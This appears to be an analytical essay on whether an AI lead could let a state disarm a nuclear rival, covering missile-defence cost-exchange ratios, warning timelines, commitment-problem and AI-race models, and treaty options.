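The cost-exchange ratio is what one side has to spend to counter each dollar the other side spends. In Pimpale's example, B can build another missile for $1 million, but A needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. If B spends $100 million on 100 missiles, A has to spend $1 billion, so B can easily stay ahead. If AI reduces the price of A's interceptor to $100,000 and B's missile still costs $1 million, A can stop the same 100 missiles for $10 million.

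In this example the interceptor becomes 100 times cheaper. But Pimpale forecasts that in the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper. That would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. A might still win an arms race at that price if it were much richer than B, but B would no longer be hopelessly outmatched.

The example also assumes A needs only one interceptor for each missile. The table shows A's cost of responding to one more $1 million missile under less favourable assumptions. With a hit rate of 55%, A needs six shots at each object to have a 99% chance of hitting it.

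| What A has to do | Interceptors needed | At $10 million each | At $1 million each | At $100,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit one warhead without ever missing | 1 | $10 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Hit one warhead with a 55% hit rate | 6 | $60 million | $6 million | $600,000 |
| Do the same when ten decoys look like warheads | 66 | $660 million | $66 million | $6.6 million |
| Reach the missile from orbit soon after launch | 1,600 | $16 billion | $1.6 billion | $160 million |

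At $100,000 per interceptor, A can afford to miss quite often, but ten good decoys are enough to restore B's advantage. Orbiting interceptors avoid some of the decoy problem because they target missiles while they are still climbing, but A needs so many that they are not cost-effective even at this price. But a real intercontinental missile costs far more than $1 million, so the last row makes B's position look better than it would be.

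Pimpale also reasonably replies that A doesn't need to shoot down every missile B builds. If a first strike destroyed 97 of B's 100 missiles, A would have to stop only three. Even with 66 interceptors for each, this would cost about $20 million at the lowest price, compared with the $100 million B spent. A would still have to pay for the weapons used in the strike, and for spare interceptors in case more missiles survived than expected.

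In his longer piece, he imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit and thousands on the ground. By the American Physical Society's ratio, those in orbit could try to stop about 60 missiles launched together. That might be enough to handle the missiles left after a successful strike on China, but not the hundreds China could fire if it launched before the strike arrived. So this defence would work only if A had already destroyed most of B's missiles on the ground.

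### How much cheaper could AI make weapons?

Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show that AI could cut costs. Research and development accounts for 28% to 48% of their spending, administration and sales for 21% to 22%, and making and launching their products for the remaining 31% to 51%.

If AI did all the research, administration and sales for free, total costs would fall to 31% to 51% of their current level, making the products two to three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, AI would also have to cut production costs by 68% to 80%. The hundredfold reduction in the interceptor example would require cutting production costs by 97% to 98%.

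Pimpale also gives some reasons to expect savings in production. Satellites use star trackers to work out which way they are facing. One can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the price covers design and testing costs, which the manufacturer has to spread over few sales.

However, either A or B could spread these costs over more units by placing a very large order, even without AI. Rocket Lab and Firefly are also young companies that spend heavily on new rockets, so research probably makes up a larger share of their costs than it would at a factory making thousands of identical interceptors. Pimpale also cites a measure on which aerospace manufacturing is more exposed to AI than 70% of industries. This means AI could affect a lot of the work, but the measure doesn't estimate how much cheaper the products would be.

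AI could save time as well, but only on some parts of a project. Suppose a weapon takes three years to design and two years to test and build. If AI made the design work ten times faster, the project would take 2.3 years instead of five. Even if AI did the design instantly, the project would still take two years. Pimpale accepts that physical experiments would eventually limit even an infinitely capable AI. Production could also be a serious limit. If interceptors in low orbit last about five years, A would have to replace 20,000 of its 100,000 every year, or about 55 a day.

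Pimpale may underestimate how quickly AI will improve. He expects AI systems to handle tasks lasting several days on their own by the early 2030s. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said that if the current trend holds, AI systems could be capable in 2027 of tasks that take a person weeks. But if AI improves faster than Pimpale expects, factories, launch sites and test ranges would become the main constraint sooner.

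His argument also depends on B not getting similar AI. He estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead of China. If A needed three years to build its new weapons and B got the same AI seven months after A, B could use it for most of those three years. If both sides' prices then fell a hundredfold, A would again have to spend $10 for every $1 B spent.

Pimpale thinks the gap could grow, because better AI helps with AI research and governments may become stricter about protecting secrets. He is therefore describing a lead of several years, or one that grows as A builds. Russia has no significant AI industry and much worse AI than China, so it is more likely to fall that far behind. But Russia has many more nuclear weapons than China, so A would have more to find and destroy.

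### Would the rival see it coming in time?

Winter-Levy and Lalwani's disagreement with Pimpale is largely about timing. Winter-Levy says the critical question is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than other states can adapt. We can express this with three lengths of time, all in years:

- A needs T_A from the start of its programme to be able to disarm B
- B notices the danger after d
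- B then needs T_B to protect enough of its weapons

If d + T_B − T_A is more than zero, B is vulnerable for that many years. The figures below are invented, except for Pimpale's estimate that A would need two to five years once it had a large enough lead in AI.

| A needs (T_A) | B notices after (d) | B needs (T_B) | How long B is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 year | 3 years | never |
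| 5 years | 3 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| 2 years | 1 year | 3 years | 2 years |
| 2 years | 1 year | 6 months | never |

The last row matters because many of B's responses are quick. B would need years to build new submarines, but far less time to send more of its existing ones to sea, move its launchers out of their garrisons, or make simple decoys. These steps would immediately make the peacetime surprise attack Pimpale describes harder, although keeping forces on alert has its own dangers.

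A would then look for ways around B's response. Pimpale expects A, with its better AI, to find them faster than B can adapt, so a fix that would once have protected B for several years might protect it for only months. This is probably his best argument against relying on the Cold War record, in which both sides had to wait for human engineers.

Winter-Levy replies that technology is only part of the delay. Even after a breakthrough, A's armed forces would have to test new systems, change their plans and train people to use them. They would be especially careful with an operation where a mistake could kill millions of people. He thinks these political and institutional delays would last longer than many of the technical ones. Geist argues that some of the problems may be too hard to compute even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

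Winter-Levy and Lalwani are less confident about what would happen in a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it within weeks or months. Lalwani says this could substantially change the strategic calculation. B might then face methods nobody had thought of and have very little time to respond.

Whether B notices in time depends on how A gets its advantage. B would find it much harder to spot better analysis of intelligence that A already collects than new satellites, drones or missile defences. Better analysis could expose many mobile launchers, but A would still lack the sensors to follow every submarine and the interceptors to stop the missiles that survived. So the methods that are easiest to hide seem unlikely to disarm B completely.

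Pimpale suggests that A could hide some of the larger projects too, for example by disguising nuclear weapons in orbit as a space data centre. Putting the weapons there would violate the Outer Space Treaty, and a single spy could reveal them. A would also find it hard to hide the purpose of 100,000 interceptors that it had to keep replacing.

For these reasons, Winter-Levy and Lalwani's view seems more likely to be right about the mid-2030s, if AI progress is gradual and the leader is only a year or so ahead. China's mobile launchers could become much more vulnerable by then, but enough of its submarines would probably survive to keep a strike extremely risky. A lead of several years would be more dangerous, particularly if B was slow to respond. The Soviet Union took years to fix its submarines' weaknesses, and Pimpale thinks A might need only two years.

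## What happens while a rival's second strike is becoming vulnerable?

Even if A, the AI leader, learns to track B's submarines and stop its missiles, B will probably still be able to retaliate for some months or years. During that time both governments may be able to see that A will soon be able to demand much more than it can now, and that B may never again be in such a strong position to refuse.

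### A promise A can't make binding

A could promise B not to exploit its new capability. B has little reason to believe this, because A would gain by breaking the promise once it could disarm B, and no court could make A keep it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell shows that such a problem can cause a war even when both states know everything relevant about each other.

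In his model, two states, A and B, divide a benefit that renews itself every period, such as the income from a territory. A is growing stronger. To keep B from attacking now, A has to offer B at least as much as B expects from a war. A can give B the whole benefit today, but it can't credibly promise to be generous later, because a stronger A will insist on at least what it could get by fighting. If A's power grows enough in a short time, even the most generous offer A can credibly make is worth less to B than fighting now.

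Suppose A's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ, and war would destroy a fraction d of the prize's value. If both states care almost as much about the future as about the present, B prefers war when

Δ(1 − d) > d

| Share of the prize that war destroys | Rise in A's chance of winning needed for B to attack |
|---|---|
| 10% | more than 11 points |
| 25% | more than 33 points |
| 40% | more than 67 points |
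| 50% or more | no rise is large enough |

So B would not start a war that destroyed half the prize, even if A were about to go from certain defeat to certain victory.

Powell thinks that uncertainty explains some wars poorly. After Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, Britain became more confident that Hitler wanted more than it was willing to concede, and this made Britain more willing to fight. Similarly, better intelligence about A's AI programme could make war more likely if it convinced B that the programme would work.

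### Would B start a war that could ruin it?

A two-period example shows how much B would risk. The prize is worth 1 in each period, and B values both periods equally. A's chance of winning a war in the first period is p1. In the second, A will be able to disarm B and take everything.

If B attacks now and wins, it keeps the prize for both periods, so war is worth 2(1 − p1) − c_B to B. If B stays at peace, it gets at most 1 now and nothing later. B therefore fights only if

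c_B < 1 − 2p1

If A has a 30% chance of winning now, B will accept war costs of up to 0.4 of the prize's value, so it would not start a nuclear war that cost it ten times the prize. The costs that make A's threats hard to believe also deter B from attacking first.

But B might lose more than the prize if A disarmed it. A could replace B's government or occupy its territory, for example. If this further loss is L, staying at peace is worth only 1 − L to B, and the limit rises to

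1 − 2p1 + L

If L, the further loss, is 5, B would accept costs of up to 5.4, assuming that fighting prevents this loss even if B is defeated. If defeat would bring the same loss, the limit is 3.9.

B's decision to attack also depends on how likely it thinks A's programme is to succeed. Suppose B puts that probability at u and expects to keep the whole prize if the programme fails. B will then attack only if war would cost it less than u(1 + L) − 2p1. With L still at 5, this limit is 5.4 if B is certain the programme will succeed and 2.4 if B thinks the chance is even. At 10% the limit is zero, so B would not attack even if war cost it nothing.

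B would also do better to wait if the danger is still several periods away, since it can enjoy the prize in the meantime and attack later if it has to. War is therefore most likely just before A can disarm B. B is unlikely to know exactly when that is, so it might attack too early or wait too long.

### Attacking the data centres

B might not need to fight an all-out war to stop A. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) examine the argument that the United States must race to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The argument depends on ASI giving the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman point out that ASI could do this only if it undermined other states' nuclear deterrents before those states could catch up or interfere.

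But if ASI could do all this, a nuclear rival would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. It might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping the war would stay limited.

Katzke and Futerman think a state could avoid a serious risk of war in only three situations:

- Its rivals don't understand what ASI could do. In that case, nobody else is racing and the state has no need to race either.
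- It can hide its progress. This would be hard, because others could monitor its energy use, supply chains and researchers.
- Its rivals think they have a good enough chance of winning the race themselves. The race would then be so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

The two-period example gives a rough idea of how much risk B might take. With L at 5, B loses 6 if A's programme succeeds, counting both the second period's prize and the further loss. Suppose an attack on A's data centres has an even chance of stopping the programme, which would otherwise be certain to succeed. If B would lose 20 in a nuclear exchange, the attack is worthwhile if the chance of an exchange is below 18%. If B would lose 100, the chance has to be below about 3%. An attack that only delayed the programme might also be worthwhile if B needed just another year to protect its weapons.

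Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which lagging states regularly ended up in direct military conflict. This is weak evidence, since the players were not risking real cities. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* predicts a less drastic response, at least at first. If China were about to build an AI that could keep improving itself, the article argues, the United States might rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centres, and China or Russia might do the same to the United States.

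Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give several reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop the programme, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think a state would be especially likely to take such a risk if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly.

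In the example, that would mean u rising from near zero to near one in a few months. B might ignore A's programme for years and then suddenly become willing to take very large risks to stop it.

### A race that disaster doesn't slow

B could also try to overtake A. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which two states compete to be the first to deploy AGI. With probability π, the AGI is safe and produces a prize worth V. The follower gets a share S of this prize and the leader gets the rest. If the AGI isn't safe, it causes a disaster that costs each state D. The leader also pays an investment cost I. The two states can therefore expect

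- for the leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- for the follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The disaster term is the same for both, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better if

V > I/((1 − 2S)π)

But the leader can expect a net gain from deploying AGI only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π)

Tan calls the gap between these two values the "suicide region". If V is in this gap, a state deploys AGI even though it expects to lose by it, because it would lose more if its rival deployed first. If the AGI is 90% likely to be safe, I is 1, D is 100 and the follower gets nothing, the region runs from 1.1 to 12.2. Raising D to 1,000 extends the upper end to 112. A worse disaster therefore makes the states' behaviour more harmful to themselves without making either more cautious.

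Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that doesn't attack can expect to survive. If π is now the chance that a disarming strike succeeds, attacking is worthwhile only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. This is the break-even rule for a disarming strike with the cost of preparing it added. A larger D makes an attack less attractive because the attacker could have avoided the disaster by waiting.

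The result depends on what each state thinks will happen if it waits. Tan assumes that the rival will then deploy AGI, with the same chance of disaster. If the rival would also wait, neither state would face the disaster, and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan acknowledges that a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon reaches a different result. In that model, states choose whether to race at all, and both can hold back if the shared danger outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan models a race already under way, when it may be too late for either side to trust the other to stop.

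### Would the leader's victory be total?

Tan assumes that S is close to zero because the first state with AGI would dominate the other in every field. On this view, the follower would no longer have a credible second strike. Katzke and Futerman also assume that ASI would provide a decisive military advantage, but only to show what follows from the argument for racing. They don't claim that the assumption is true.

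We can test how much this matters by letting the follower keep part of the prize. The other figures in the table are unchanged, with D at 100.

| Follower's share (S) | A state would rather lead than follow if V is above | A state can expect a net gain from deploying if V is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 12.2 |
| 25% | 2.2 | 16.3 |
| 40% | 5.6 | 20.4 |
| 47.6% | 23.3 | 23.3 |

The suicide region disappears only when the follower gets almost half the prize. So a secure second strike would not necessarily stop a dangerous race, because the states might still compete for AGI's economic benefits.

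It would make a much larger difference to whether B attacked. If B expects to keep a share k of the prize in the second period, it will accept war costs only up to 1 − 2p1 − k + L. If B's second strike survives, A can't easily replace B's government, so L should be close to zero. With p1 at 0.3, B then has no reason to attack as long as it expects to keep at least 40% of the prize.

Even if B lost its second strike, A might still find war costly enough to let B keep some of the prize, as the years of the American nuclear monopoly suggest. If B expected to keep 30% of the prize and suffer a further loss of 1, it would accept war costs of at most 1.1, compared with 5.4 when it expected to lose everything.

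But B's leaders will act on what they expect, and they can read what people in A's country write. Katzke and Futerman point to Dario Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies, which includes the phrases "robust military superiority" and "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese or Russian leader who took this seriously might assume that L was very large. A could therefore provoke an attack by exaggerating what its AI would be able to do.

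### Revealing a capability can destroy it

A could avoid alarming B by keeping its progress secret, but B won't concede anything to a capability it doesn't know about. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long 2017) introduces this problem with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy the world if anyone attacks the country. The machine fails to deter an attack because the Soviet Union hasn't yet told anyone about it.

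If A reveals its capability, B can start looking for a countermeasure. Even a small improvement in B's defences could erase A's gain. In the earlier example, where the harm to A from a failed strike is 100 times the value of the whole issue, this would happen if B's response cut the strike's reliability from 99.9% to 99.5%.

A also has to convince B that the capability is real. It could tell B where one of B's submarines was on a particular day, but B would then know that something was revealing its submarines' positions. A vaguer announcement would reveal less, but B would have less reason to believe it. Mahnken notes in *Selective Disclosure* that states sometimes release information to make rivals spend money defending against a capability they only partly understand. B might reasonably suspect A of doing the same.

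In *Conceal or Reveal*, Green and Long argue that states in a long peacetime competition sometimes have good reason to reveal capabilities that depend on secrecy, although most earlier research concluded that they have little reason to. They find that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could be duplicated and the state's rival might not be able to respond effectively. Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence*, discuss the further danger that the technology will spread.

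AI might make it easier to reveal a capability safely. If A could invent new ways to find submarines faster than B could block the old ones, it could reveal one method to prove that it can find them and keep another for use in a war. But a disarming strike has to defeat submarines, mobile launchers and command networks at almost the same time. If A had several ways to find submarines but only one way to find mobile launchers, it could not safely reveal how it found the launchers.

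A might therefore reveal its capability only at the last moment and give B a few days to concede. This would leave B little time to develop countermeasures, but it would be extremely dangerous. B would have to decide quickly whether A was bluffing, and might fire its weapons because it expected to lose them.

### Larger arsenals and faster launches

B could respond before A reveals anything, for example by building more weapons. If A has an independent 99% chance of destroying each launcher, and each launcher carries one warhead, increasing B's force from 300 launchers to 1,000 cuts A's chance of destroying them all from 4.9% to about 0.004%. This would help much less if all the launchers had a common weakness, such as a command network that A could disable.

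A larger arsenal is expensive to maintain. Powell points out that a state may prefer to fight if deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than trying to eliminate the threat. This seems unlikely between nuclear states. If the extra weapons cost B 5% of the prize's value every year, B would take 20 years to spend as much as the whole prize is worth, and even that is far less than the cost of a nuclear war.

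The blog post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that such measures probably only gain time, and that even a nuclear state will eventually lose its power if its AI industry can't match the leader's. But that time could be very valuable if B used it to develop better AI or negotiate.

B could respond more quickly by changing how it would launch the weapons it already has. It could plan to fire as soon as its sensors detect an attack (launch on warning), let local commanders launch without further orders, or automate more of the process. Each of these changes would make a disarming strike less likely to succeed but an accidental war more likely.

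Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that states with less confidence in their second strikes will be more willing to take risks with AI. A state that fears losing its weapons in the first few minutes of a war might accept a fast but unreliable system, whereas a confident state has little to gain from one.

Horowitz thinks this could explain why senior American officials have shown little enthusiasm for AI in the core of the nuclear system, while Russia has been interested in uncrewed nuclear-armed vehicles. He expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to be relatively tempted by automation too. These examples fit his argument, but he says there isn't yet enough evidence to test it, and that dictators may also like automation because they don't trust their own soldiers.

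An AI warning system would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones. Its operators might also trust it too much. Horowitz describes an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people monitored a task, some with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse. They missed events that the aid didn't point out, and followed its advice even when reliable information contradicted it.

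Suppose B's warning system produces one convincing false alarm every ten years on average, and its officers recognize 99% of them as false. B then has about a 2% chance of launching by mistake over 20 years. If the officers trust the system more and catch only 90%, the chance rises to 18%.

Horowitz also gives reasons to be less worried. Armed forces want their weapons to work and don't like giving up control. AI could detect a real launch sooner and give leaders more time to think. Uncrewed submarines could stay at sea for much longer, which might make a small nuclear force safer. He expects the greatest danger early on, when people trust a new technology more than they should. With more experience, their trust should better match how well it works.

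This is a problem for A as well as B, because if B launches by mistake, its missiles will hit A's cities. By making B's weapons more vulnerable, A may increase its own risk of a nuclear attack long before it can prevent one.

### Could a treaty serve both sides?

B would benefit from a treaty that limited A's ability to disarm it. A would also have a reason to sign, because to gain that ability it has to get through a period in which B is frightened and still armed. Pimpale thinks A would have no reason to sign, since it would be giving up an enormous advantage. That would be true if A could gain the advantage without danger.

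Suppose A would gain half the issue by becoming able to disarm B, and that getting there would add w to the chance of a nuclear war. If such a war would leave A worse off than it is now by N times the value of the issue, A does better to sign when

w > 0.5/(0.5 + N)

A should sign if the extra risk is above 4.8% when N is 10, or above 0.5% when N is 100. In the false-alarm example, B's greater trust in its warning system added 16 percentage points of risk over 20 years, well above both limits. This reasoning works only if the treaty would make B's nuclear posture safer. Pimpale could still be right if A expected to disarm B before B noticed anything.

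Katzke and Futerman similarly describe the choice to race for ASI as a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer to hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In their illustration, each state's payoff is 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that the other will. If racing alone were worth 8, that threshold would rise to 33%. If it were worth more than 10, a state would race whatever it expected the other to do. A leader who believes that winning the race would bring total victory is therefore the least likely to sign an agreement to hold back.

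The commitment problem applies to treaties too, since A could sign one and later break or leave it. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty strictly limited American and Soviet missile defences. The United States left in 2002, after giving six months' notice, because it wanted to build defences that the treaty banned.

But B could benefit from a treaty that A might leave, as long as A couldn't break it quickly or secretly. In the earlier timing example, B was vulnerable for a year because it noticed A's five-year programme only after three years. If inspectors discovered the programme after six months, B would be ready a year and a half before A.

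The software A uses to analyse satellite images would be hard to count or inspect. But A would probably also need interceptors in orbit or large networks of underwater sensors, which are harder to hide, so a treaty limiting those could protect B even if it didn't cover software. This general aim has a precedent in a 1990 joint statement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union said they wanted to remove incentives for a nuclear first strike and give priority to weapons that could survive one.

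Limiting B's warheads at the same time might be a mistake. Horowitz suggests that a state with a larger arsenal or better launch vehicles may have less need for dangerous uses of AI. If a treaty kept B's arsenal small while A's sensors continued to improve, B might turn to launch on warning or automation instead.

Smaller agreements would be easier to reach. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Horowitz proposes an agreement on accidents involving autonomous military systems, modelled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. These measures could reduce the risk of accidents, but they wouldn't stop A from building the means to disarm B. A treaty that prevented this would probably be easiest to negotiate before either state was confident of being the leader, because each would still have reason to fear ending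 up as B.
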